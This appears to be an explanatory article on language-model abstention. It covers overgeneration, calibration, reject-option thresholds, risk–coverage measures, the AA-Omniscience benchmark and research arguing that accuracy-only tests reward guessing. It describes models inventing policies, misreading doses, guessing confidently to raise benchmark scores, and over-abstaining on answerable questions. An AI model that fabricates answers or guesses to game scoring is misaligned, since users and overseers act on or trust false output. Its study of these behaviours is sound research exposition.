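# When language models should abstain: risk, reliability and the cost of generating too much in dialogue, reasoning and visual question answering

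## What abstention and overgeneration are

A language model is a program that continues a text, so when given a question, it produces a likely answer. Abstention means withholding that answer because it is unknown or unsupported, for example by replying "I don't know". Overgeneration means producing output that the system should have withheld or cut short.

A shop's support chatbot works from a refund policy that covers only unopened goods. A customer asks about headphones she opened five weeks ago. The chatbot replies that customers may return opened items within sixty days for store credit, a rule that does not exist. A better reply would state what the policy covers and pass the question to staff.

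Suppose a pupil asks a model how long a pump takes to empty a 300-litre tank but forgets to give the pump's rate. The model writes several pages, in which it tries ten litres a minute, rereads the problem, tries other rates and settles on thirty minutes. It could have answered in two lines that the rate is missing and that the time is 300 litres divided by the rate.

Someone photographs a medicine bottle in poor light and asks how strong the tablets are. The drug's name is legible, but the number after it could be 5 or 15. The assistant answers "5 mg". It could have given the name, said it couldn't read the number and asked for a sharper picture.

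### The forms of overgeneration and who pays for them

Overgeneration takes three forms. The first is an unwarranted answer, which has no basis, like the sixty-day rule or the "5 mg". The second is unsupported extra claims added to an otherwise sound answer. For example, the chatbot might correctly quote the rule for unopened goods and then invent the claim that refunds arrive within three days. The third is computation that continues after it stops being useful, such as everything after the discovery of the missing rate in the pump example.

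According to *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), a model needs both the evidence in front of it and patterns from its training, but it makes unsupported claims when it presents material from training alone as though the evidence backed it. On this account, the chatbot could have mentioned that many shops give store credit for opened goods, as long as it did not present this as the policy of this shop.

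Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) document a parallel to the pump case in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*. They removed one number from each of 582 school mathematics problems, discarded any that remained solvable, and gave the broken and intact versions to models from early 2025 or before. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, produced an average of 1,226 tokens (words or pieces of words) for intact problems and 3,246 for broken ones, and abstained on only 16.5% of the broken ones. GPT-4o, without such training, produced about 200 tokens for either version and abstained on 46.9% of the broken ones. The reasoning models' output often identified the gap early but continued anyway. Long reasoning did not rule out abstention, however, since OpenAI's o1 wrote far more than GPT-4o and abstained more often, on 55.7%. All of these models are now old, and *Rewarding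 Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that training can improve abstention on underspecified tasks.

The harm and expense fall on different people. The user acts on the error: a patient who needs 15 mg and trusts the "5 mg" reading may take three 15 mg tablets. Someone else often has to check the output, such as the support agent who reads the chat log or the pharmacist who takes the call. Extra claims make checking harder because nothing marks which sentence to doubt. The operator pays for every token of output and may also have to honour what the chatbot promised. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that incorrect chains of reasoning tend to run longer than correct ones, so wrong answers can also be the most expensive to produce. If the system withholds a wrong answer only after finishing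 it, the user is protected but the operator has still paid for the whole answer.

A system can also over-abstain, which means abstaining on a question it would have answered correctly. A chatbot that sends every customer to a member of staff never invents a rule, but it is useless. Over-abstention is harder to count than it looks. In *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024) sort test results by whether the question had an answer and whether the model gave one, and they count every abstention on an answerable question as a miss. Some of those abstentions will have replaced a wrong answer, as abstention is meant to do. To count true over-abstentions, a tester has to make the model answer anyway and see how often it is right.

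### Reasons to abstain

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao et al., 2025), a survey of research on abstention, examines the subject from the perspectives of the query, the model and human values. From the query perspective, the problem is in the question or the evidence supplied with it. For example, "What causes the symptoms?" doesn't specify the symptoms, and nobody can yet tell what the fastest form of transport will be in 2050. From the model perspective, the question has an answer, but the model lacks it. The survey's example is the occupation of Christoph Schlingensief, a German director too obscure for a model to have learned much about him. The survey also counts refusals of harmful requests as abstention, on grounds of human values, but these are a separate subject because the model may well have the answer it withholds.

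A question is unanswerable if the available evidence supports no single answer, whatever the model knows. Fan and colleagues define this precisely for mathematics. Let P be the premises of a problem, Q the question, and F(P, Q) the set of answers that resolve Q and follow logically from P. A well-posed problem has exactly one such answer, so |F(P, Q)| = 1. If one premise is removed, leaving P′, that premise was essential if |F(P′, Q)| ≠ 1. The pump problem is not well-posed because the information the pupil supplied does not determine the number of minutes. The definition does not refer to any model, so a better model could not determine the number either.

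Wen and colleagues use separate measures for whether a question can be answered and whether the model knows the answer. A function a(x) scores how answerable a question x is, while c(x, y) scores the model's confidence in a particular answer y. If either score is zero, the system abstains completely. For values in between, the designer chooses how to combine the scores.

The usual method of abstention is to estimate how uncertain the model's answer is and abstain when the uncertainty is too high. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) labelled questions as answerable with a correct reply, answerable with a wrong reply, or unanswerable. It found that telling answerable from unanswerable questions took a different signal from the one that catches wrong replies, so low confidence does not catch both kinds of case. The pattern held in five models of up to 14 billion parameters (small by current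 standards), and also for real users' questions that rested on false presuppositions. A model may show no uncertainty when it answers such a question. Asked when Marie Curie won her third Nobel Prize, it might give the same year every time, although she won only two.

Tests of abstention often blur the distinction between unanswerable questions and questions that a particular model cannot answer. AbstentionBench, a varied collection of questions, labels each one only as answerable or unanswerable. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that a mathematics problem far beyond a model's ability therefore counts as answerable, so the model loses marks for replying "I don't know", even though that may be its most sensible reply. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) criticizes existing benchmarks more broadly for classifying questions the same way for every model, without identifying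 why a particular model cannot answer.

The reason for abstaining determines the remedy. A search or a stronger model can supply Schlingensief's occupation, but only the pupil can supply the pump's rate, and we can only wait to learn about transport in 2050. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) makes a related distinction for classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. It separates novelty rejection, for inputs unlike anything in the training data, from ambiguity rejection, for inputs in regions where the model cannot recover the right category. More training data can fix novelty but often doesn't reduce ambiguity, for instance when the recorded features do not determine the category.

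### Alternatives to a full answer

"I don't know" is the simplest alternative, but it leaves out any part of the answer the system does have. A partial answer gives only the supported part, such as a drug's name without its strength. A clarifying question asks the user for the missing information. A hedged answer commits to a reply but adds a warning, and deferral passes the question to a person or a stronger system.

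*PassiveQA* (2026) proposes that a system answer when almost no required information is missing, ask when some is missing and the user could supply it, and abstain when nearly everything is missing or the gap cannot be filled. Under this rule, the system would ask the pupil about the pump. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) tests an instruction that also depends on what the model can do with the user's reply. For example, several acts have recorded "Now That We Found Love", so "who sings it?" is ambiguous. Under this instruction, a model that can name two of them has a reason to ask which version the user means, but a model that can name only one should simply answer, since no clarification would change its answer. This avoids a pointless exchange, but a user who meant another version gets the wrong singer with no warning. Naming the version along with the singer would alert the user and add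 only a few words.

Researchers disagree about whether a hedged answer is an abstention. In *TRAPSBench* (2026), a set of physics questions about videos, a reply such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to go left" counts as an answer because the model has committed to one. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* instructs graders to look for explicit uncertainty, so they could well class the same reply as an abstention. Wen and colleagues call such mixtures partial abstention. Researchers also classify clarifying questions differently. Fan and colleagues count a request for the missing number as abstaining, while *PassiveQA* treats asking and abstaining as separate categories. Abstention rates from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same model.

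The stricter rule in *TRAPSBench* seems safer for the user, who still comes away with the answer "left". However, Wen and colleagues cite an experiment in which hedges like "I'm not sure, but..." lowered people's confidence in a system and made them less inclined to accept its responses. This protects users when the answer is wrong but may lead them to reject a right one, so the value of a hedge depends on how accurate the underlying confidence estimate is.

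Deferral requires someone to handle the deferred cases, but Hendrickx and colleagues note that it can still save labour as long as only a small share of all cases reaches the human expert.

### How a model produces text, and what its confidence means

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and everything written so far, then selects one and appends it. It stops when it selects a special token that marks the end. The selection usually involves some chance, so the same question can yield different answers. The model produces "I don't know" in the same way, if training has made those tokens likely at that point, and no separate routine first checks whether the model has the answer.

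The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages of training. In pre-training, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples, from which it learns general patterns of language and fact. Fine-tuning continues the training on a narrower set of examples, such as questions paired with good replies, and some of those replies can be abstentions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs and receives positive or negative feedback on them, either from human preferences or, in fields like mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the result. What this feedback rewards explains much of why models guess. Developers also use reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before the final answer.

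Confidence is a score for how likely an answer is to be correct. A confidence estimator, the method that supplies the score, may use the token probabilities, ask the model for a percentage, or sample several answers and measure how far they agree. Calibration is how closely these scores match the fraction of answers that are correct. If a model gives 100 answers, each with a stated confidence of 80%, it is well calibrated at that level if 80 are right and overconfident if only 60 are. In the research that Wen and colleagues survey, stated confidence tends to be too high, and token probabilities are not reliably calibrated either.

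A well-calibrated model may still be unable to tell which questions it should leave unanswered. A model that is right 60% of the time and attaches "60%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but the score can't help identify the errors. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in small models trained to decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem or delegate it to a stronger system. One version of Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on explanations from a stronger model, chose to solve 82.4% of a set of mathematics problems and could solve 81.8%, meaning that at least one of five attempts succeeded. Although these totals nearly match, only 79.0% of its individual decisions were correct, which is worse than the 81.8% it would have scored by attempting everything. A version trained with reinforcement learning made the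 correct decision on 87.8% of the problems.

### The reject option

The idea of letting a machine decline to answer long predates language models. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), Chow studied how machines that read worn or badly printed characters could make the fewest errors for a given rate of rejection. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow described the optimum rule, under which the machine rejects an input when the probability of its best guess falls below a threshold. How bad an error is compared with a rejection determines that threshold.

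## When an answer is worth the risk

The reasoning behind Chow's threshold also gives a rule for a language model. Let p be the probability that the model's answer is correct. A correct answer earns r_cor, an incorrect one earns r_inc (usually a negative number) and an abstention earns r_ref. On average, answering earns p × r_cor + (1 − p) × r_inc, so the model should answer when that sum is at least r_ref. Subtracting r_inc from both sides leaves p × (r_cor − r_inc) ≥ r_ref − r_inc. A correct answer is worth more than an incorrect one, so r_cor − r_inc is positive, and dividing by it gives the rule:

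answer when p ≥ (r_ref − r_inc) / (r_cor − r_inc)

Suppose the shop with the refund chatbot loses nothing on a correct answer, $5 of staff time on each question the chatbot passes on, and $50 on an average wrong answer. The chatbot should then answer when p is at least (50 − 5)/50, or 0.9. Suppose customers also lose $50 by acting on a wrong answer. The formula doesn't specify whose losses to count, but if the shop counts its customers' losses as its own, the threshold rises to (100 − 5)/100, or 0.95.

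### The error penalty and the threshold

Only the differences between payoffs affect the threshold, so two of the three can take convenient values: 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an abstention. That leaves the error penalty λ, the number of points a wrong answer loses. In the shop's first calculation, a correct answer is $5 better than passing the question on and a wrong one is $45 worse, so λ = 9. With payoffs of 1, −λ and 0, the rule becomes:

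answer when p ≥ t, where t = λ/(1 + λ)

At λ = 0 the confidence threshold t is 0, and even a wild guess is worth making because a wrong answer carries no penalty. The threshold is 0.5 at λ = 1, 0.75 at λ = 3 and 0.9 at λ = 9. It stays below 1 for any finite penalty, so certainty is never required. A designer who finds it hard to name a penalty can choose a threshold first and calculate the penalty from λ = t/(1 − t). For example, someone who would accept at most a 1 in 20 chance of error on an answer has a threshold of 0.95 and therefore a penalty of 19.

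Abstaining often inconveniences the user, who leaves without an answer or waits for staff. If each abstention loses k points, then r_ref = −k and the threshold falls to t = (λ − k)/(1 + λ). Setting k = 0.2 lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 when λ = 1, but only from 0.95 to 0.94 when λ = 19. If k is as large as λ, abstaining is no better than being wrong and the system should always answer.

The rule depends on an accurate p. At λ = 9, an answer with a 90% chance of being correct breaks even, because 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. If a confidence estimator gives 90% to answers that are correct only 70% of the time, each of those answers loses 2 points on average. Using a single λ for every question is also a simplification, because misreading a tablet's strength does more harm than getting a film's release date wrong. A shared threshold would be too lax for questions about tablets or too strict for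 questions about films.

### Three policies on 1,000 questions

Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions. Under policy A, it answers all of them and gets 700 right. Under policy B, it answers only the 600 on which it is most confident and gets 570 right. Under policy C, it answers only the 300 on which it is most confident and gets 297 right. The score is the number of correct answers minus λ for each wrong one. The score in the last column also subtracts 0.2 for each abstention.

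| Policy | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 9 | λ = 19 | λ = 19, k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 300 | 0 | **700** | 400 | −2,000 | −5,000 | −5,000 |
| B | 570 | 30 | 400 | 570 | **540** | **300** | 0 | −80 |
| C | 297 | 3 | 700 | 297 | 294 | 270 | **240** | **100** |

Policy A is best when errors carry no penalty, B at penalties of 1 and 9, and C at 19. B overtakes A at about λ = 0.48, and C overtakes B at about λ = 10.1.

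The threshold applies to each answer rather than to a policy's average accuracy, as policy B illustrates. B gives C's 300 answers plus 300 less confident ones, of which 273 (91%) are correct. Its overall accuracy is 95%, which equals the threshold at λ = 19. At that penalty, however, the less confident answers fall below the threshold and lose 240 points, which cancels everything the confident ones earned. At λ = 9 they are above the threshold and worth giving. Policy A adds another 400 answers, of which only 130 are correct, so they are worth giving only when the penalty for errors is very small.

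If each abstention loses 0.2 points, C is still the best policy at λ = 19, but its lead over B shrinks from 240 points to 180 because it abstains 300 more times. At 0.8 points per abstention, the two would tie. The abstention penalty also separates B from a system that never answers. Both score 0 at λ = 19 without the penalty, but a 0.2-point penalty lowers B's score to −80 and the other system's to −200.

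All these scores are calculated as if the observed error rates were exact. Policy C made only three errors, so its true error rate could easily be 2% instead of 1%, and an operator who needs a guarantee has to allow for that.

### Coverage and selective risk

A designer who does not yet know the penalty λ needs a description of the system that doesn't depend on it. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures from earlier research on classifiers. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Policy A has a coverage of 100% and a selective risk of 30%, B has 60% and 5%, and C has 30% and 1%.

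These are three points on the model's risk–coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold for answering varies. To draw one, a tester has the model answer every question, ranks the answers by confidence and works down the ranking, calculating coverage and risk at each step. Suppose five answers, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. If the model gives only the first answer, coverage is 20% and risk is 0. Risk stays at 0 at 40% coverage, rises to 1/3 at 60%, falls to 1/4 at 80% and rises to 2/5 at 100%.

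The area under the curve summarizes it in one number, and lower is better. It is the integral of r(c) from c = 0 to c = 1, where r(c) is the selective risk at coverage c. With only five answers, the average of the five risks is a fair approximation, about 0.20 here. A perfect ranking, with both wrong answers last, would lower it to 0.13. A ranking unrelated to correctness would average 0.40, the same as the model's overall error rate. The area can't reach zero for a model that makes mistakes, so it depends on the quality of both the answers and the ranking.

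The area gives equal weight to every level of coverage, including levels that no operator would choose. One curve might be lower for the most confident tenth of answers, while another is lower everywhere else. A hospital that wants only near-certain answers would prefer the first, even if the second has the smaller area.

Coverage and selective risk are enough to work out the score at any penalty. When abstaining is free, the average score per question is:

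coverage × (1 − (1 + λ) × selective risk)

For B at λ = 9, this is 0.6 × (1 − 10 × 0.05) = 0.3, which matches the 300 points in the table. A designer with a risk–coverage curve can use this formula to find the coverage with the highest score for a given penalty. Under the formula, a system earns a positive score only if its selective risk is below 1/(1 + λ), which is 10% at λ = 9 and 5% at λ = 19.

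### Why single scores mislead

Most tests report simpler measures. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, so an abstention counts the same as a wrong answer. The hallucination rate, as Zhang and colleagues use the term, is the share of all questions answered wrongly, so an abstention counts the same as a correct answer. Accuracy on answered questions excludes abstentions.

Policy A has the highest accuracy, at 70% against 57% for B and 29.7% for C. Ranking by hallucination rate reverses the order, with C at 0.3%, B at 3% and A at 30%. C also has the highest accuracy on answered questions, at 99%. None of these metrics accounts for how harmful an error is, but the first two implicitly assume a penalty. Accuracy ranks systems as the score does at λ = 0, and the hallucination rate ranks them as the score does when λ is very large. Some researchers subtract the hallucination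 rate from accuracy, which is the same as choosing λ = 1.

A system can lower its hallucination rate without being better at choosing when to abstain. If policy A withheld half its answers at random, it would give about 350 correct answers and 150 wrong ones. Its hallucination rate would fall from 30% to 15%, but its selective risk would still be 30%, so each answer a user received would be just as likely to be wrong.

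Selective risk can also mislead when models differ in coverage. Zhang and colleagues describe one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first has a lower hallucination rate (0.05% against 8%), but the second has higher accuracy (72% against 4.95%). Neither measure shows which model is better at abstaining, because the second might also be right 99% of the time if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

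Comparing systems at equal coverage removes this dependence on the choice of penalty. If two systems answer the same share of questions, the one with the lower selective risk scores higher at every λ, and a penalty for each abstention lowers both scores by the same amount.

Zhang and colleagues use this method to compare selective answering, in which a system withholds answers that a confidence estimator scores too low, with abstention training, which teaches the model itself when to abstain. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with an abstention method called TruthRL. The trained model answered 72.7% of the questions in TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. They adjusted the confidence threshold for the original model until it also answered 72.7%. The trained model had the lower selective risk, but this alone does not show that it had become better at abstaining, since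 its answers may have improved instead.

This works only if at least one of the two systems has an adjustable threshold. Two finished products that each answer a fixed share of questions and give no confidence scores can be measured at only one point each, so anyone comparing them has to choose a penalty.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a prominent benchmark that deducts points for wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then discarded or rewrote any that were too easy, ambiguous or dependent on a particular text. Each question has a short, exact answer. One asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu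 per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, while 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect.

The models answer without search tools or documents. They are told to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The net score is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, as a percentage of all questions, so it runs from −100 to 100. This sets λ at 1. Partial answers and abstentions both count as 0, so answering raises the expected score whenever a correct reply is more likely than an incorrect one, which seems to be a less cautious standard than the one in the prompt.

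When Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. GPT-5 answered more questions correctly than Claude (39% against 36%), but its many wrong guesses left it with a negative score. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model abstaining on every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. They considered this a rare case, since the most cautious model they tested still attempted 42% of the questions. By mid-September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the ranking with 44.

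Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1 in October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it has 3,000 questions on the same number of topics. The company removed questions that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had published, and added new ones. Most models score lower as a result, and scores from the two versions are not comparable.

At the start of November 2026, before the releases of GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) listed these leaders:

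| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort), 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 (extra-high effort), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% |
| Hallucination rate (lowest first) | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

Carbon led on net score, but Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, even though the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called Carbon the least likely to hallucinate. Argon achieved its low rate partly by giving fewer correct answers. It placed outside the top three on net score, so it scored at most 46. Since it gave so few wrong answers, it must have got fewer than half the questions right.

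In the published figures, the models' order also depends heavily on the penalty for wrong answers. Fable 5.1 was correct on 68% of questions and had a net score of 46, so it was wrong on about 22%. Carbon's net score and hallucination rate imply that it was correct on about 59% and wrong on just under 5%. Fable 5.1 is therefore ahead if errors carry no penalty, but Carbon is ahead at the benchmark's penalty of 1. At λ = 9, Carbon would score between 15 and 20 and Fable 5.1 around −130, assuming neither model became more cautious.

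Carbon also answers far fewer questions, so this does not establish that it is better at recognizing its own errors. To match Carbon's results, Fable 5.1 would have to withhold about 27 more answers per 100 questions, including about 17 wrong ones. Withholding that many at random would remove only six or seven wrong answers. A good confidence estimator might come much closer to 17, but the rankings contain no data to test this.

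With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, two models can have the same net score even though one makes more errors. In an earlier comparison on the original questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 was correct on 67.2% and its predecessor, Fable 5, on 65.4%. Their net scores were level because Fable 5.1's rate of wrong answers was also about 1.8 percentage points higher. For a user who loses more from an error than they gain from a correct answer, the older model was the better choice on these questions.

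### A very low hallucination rate

The hallucination rate in these rankings differs from the one Zhang and colleagues use. To measure how often a model guesses when it does not have the answer, Artificial Analysis divides the number of wrong answers by the number of all responses that are not correct, which includes wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. Policy B's rate is 30/430, or 7%, although it answers only 3% of all questions wrongly. Policy A never abstains and all its failures are wrong answers, so its rate is 100%, and would be even if it got 999 of the 1,000 questions right.

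MiniCPM5-1B, from the Chinese laboratory OpenBMB, is a small model with one billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. In September 2026 it had the lowest hallucination rate on the original benchmark, at 1%, while the next lowest was 12%. Artificial Analysis reports in *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) that the model had the best net score in its size class, −1, because it declined to answer the vast majority of questions. Other models of about that size guessed and scored between −70 and −89 as a result.

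A net score of −1 means that MiniCPM5-1B gave more wrong answers than correct ones, so the few answers it gave were unreliable. Together with the 1% hallucination rate, the score implies that the model answered at most about one question in a hundred correctly. Its caution is still valuable, because a system could pass nearly all the questions to a stronger model instead of giving users dozens of false answers.

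One user on the model's download page took the 1% as a sign that the model was an almost ideal tool for retrieving knowledge, and asked why the developers had not advertised it. OpenBMB replied that a small model can reach such a figure by often declining to answer, and that readers should consider the figure alongside the answer rate and accuracy.

The larger MiniCPM5-2B is a similar example with more complete figures. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that it attempted 29% of the questions, got 8% of all questions right and had a hallucination rate of 22%. That rate is far below Fable 5.1's 72.6% on the original questions, so MiniCPM5-2B was less likely to guess when it lacked an answer. However, only 28% of the answers it gave were correct, compared with 72% for Fable 5.1, so users had much less reason to believe them.

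Artificial Analysis also includes the two measures separately in its overall Intelligence Index, where accuracy on AA-Omniscience contributes up to 10 points out of 100 and a low hallucination rate up to 5. A model that abstained on every question would get all 5 points for not hallucinating, the same total from the two measures as a model that answered every question and got half right and half wrong.

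## Why language models guess

If a test counts an abstention as a failure, a model scores higher by guessing. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in Nature, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests are why models still guess. They define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. They had released a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, in September 2025. Three of the four authors have worked at OpenAI.

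They argue that pre-training produces a model that generates falsehoods, even if everything in its training text is true. Later training could remove those falsehoods, they add, but developers judge models by tests that reward guessing.

### Why pre-training produces errors

A base model, which has only been pre-trained, assigns a probability to every possible text. Kalai and colleagues show that generating only valid texts is at least as hard as classifying a text as valid or not.

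Take a set of plausible texts, some valid (V) and the rest errors (E). Toss a coin. On heads, draw a valid text from the source that supplies the training data. On tails, draw one of the errors at random. The classifier has to tell which kind it has received. Any language model can do this job if we count a text as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Let err_iiv (for "is it valid?") be the share of texts that this classifier gets wrong, and let err be the share of errors among the texts the model itself generates. Theorem 1 states that

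err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small for a question such as someone's birthday, which has one correct answer and 364 incorrect ones, leaving aside leap years.

The term δ measures a weak form of miscalibration. Let T be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. Then δ is the gap between how often the model generates a text from T and how often the training source does. Pre-training tends to make this gap small because it penalizes the model for giving low probability to text that occurs. If the model put too much or too little probability on T as a whole, rescaling those probabilities would reduce the penalty, so training should already have rescaled them.

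The factor of 2 comes from the coin toss. If the classifier accepts an error, that error has a probability of 1/(2|E|) in the classification test but more than 1/|E| in the model's own output, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The classifier may also reject valid texts. If these make up a share s of the training source, they add s/2 to err_iiv. The source contains no errors, so s is all the probability it places below the threshold, and the model must place at least s − δ there. At most |V|/|E| of that can fall on valid texts, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and the rest falls on errors.

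Suppose the training data doesn't include one person's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all, including the right one. It is wrong whenever the coin lands heads, which is half the time, so err_iiv is 1/2. Because the classifier accepts no dates, T is empty and δ is 0. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364. The model's actual rate is 364/365, and both are about 99.7%.

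A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, because the reply counts as valid, and the theorem allows for this through δ. If the training source always gives a date for this person, the model puts all its probability on a text that the source never produces, so δ equals 1 and the lower bound falls below zero. A model can therefore avoid these errors only by departing from the distribution that pre-training trains it to match.

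### Facts that appear once

Spelling errors are easy to train away because spelling follows patterns, and errors about capital cities are easy to train away because the cities' names recur throughout the training text. A private person's birthday follows no pattern and may appear in only one obituary. Kalai and colleagues show that, for arbitrary facts like this, a base model's hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

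Counting the facts a model has seen gives an estimate of how many it hasn't seen, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 200 of 1,000 birthday notices are about people who appear only once, then about one in five further notices from the same source will be about someone new, whose birthday a calibrated base model has to guess.

The full bound again has correction terms. With sr for the share of facts that appear once, N for the number of training examples and |E| for the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, it holds with at least 99% probability that

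err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays, the second term is about half a percentage point. The third depends heavily on N. With δ at zero and an sr of 20%, the guaranteed error rate is at least 7.7% for a million examples and at least 18% for 100 million. The simple "at least 20%" is thus an approximation for very large datasets. Kalai and colleagues cite later experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely support the relationship.

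Rare facts do not explain every error. Authors publicize their books and articles, so most references should appear many times in the training text, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. They also attribute miscounted letters to a poor model. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", probably in part because it processes tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out as it reasons, counts reliably.

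### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If p is the probability that the model's best guess is correct, then

- guessing earns p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p on average, and abstaining earns 0;
- p cannot be negative, so guessing is never worse than abstaining, and it is better whenever p is above 0.

When wrong answers lose no points (λ = 0), how much a model gains by guessing depends on the question. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that guessing beats abstaining on a multiple-choice test even if the model has no idea of the answer, whereas on an open question the model needs at least some information. A blind guess among four options earns 0.25 points on average, while a blind guess at a birthday earns less than 0.003.

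Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards in mid-2025 to see how common such scoring is. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They included GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice exams, SWE-bench, where a software fix either passes its tests or fails, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points, but a fair reply that contains hallucinations can get 5 or 6, so "I don't know" could score lower than a made-up answer. Several of the benchmarks also use language models as graders, and these sometimes mark a long wrong answer as correct.

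Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and one of the four leaderboards stopped updating in 2025. Some tests do reward caution, such as AA-Omniscience, but Kalai and colleagues argue that a few such tests cannot outweigh the rest. A developer who makes a model more cautious may raise its score on one benchmark and lower it on nine.

They illustrate the problem with two OpenAI models and SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

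| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. Even a small error penalty reverses their ranking, with GPT-5-mini moving ahead once λ exceeds about 0.08. At λ = 1, GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 per 100 questions and o4-mini scores −56.2. Even GPT-5-mini is far from cautious enough at that penalty, since abstaining on every question would score 0. o4-mini's higher accuracy does not seem to come from greater knowledge, because GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher when the prompt told both models to guess.

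### How far the argument reaches

The theorem applies to calibrated base models, which almost nobody uses as assistants, and it does not show that later training must preserve their errors. Kalai and colleagues make this point in the preprint, where they say hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They give the example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense. OpenAI's base GPT-4 model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and it too became less calibrated after reinforcement learning. Vempala, one of the preprint's four authors, said in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that later training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

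The claim that guessing persists because of how tests score it therefore needs separate support. The two-line proof shows which strategy maximizes a model's score on a binary test, but not that training teaches models this strategy. For that, Kalai and colleagues rely on the observation that developers choose data, methods and models with benchmark scores in mind. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the guessing it causes. GPT-5-mini's many abstentions also show that a developer can release a cautious model despite the incentive.

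Benchmarks could encourage guessing by influencing which models developers release, or developers could use the same kind of scoring as a reward during training. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* treats these as separate mechanisms and gives GRPO as an example of the second. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If only a number that matches the correct answer earns a reward, "I don't know" gets the same zero as a wrong number, so training does not reinforce it. A new leaderboard would not change this unless developers also changed the reward.

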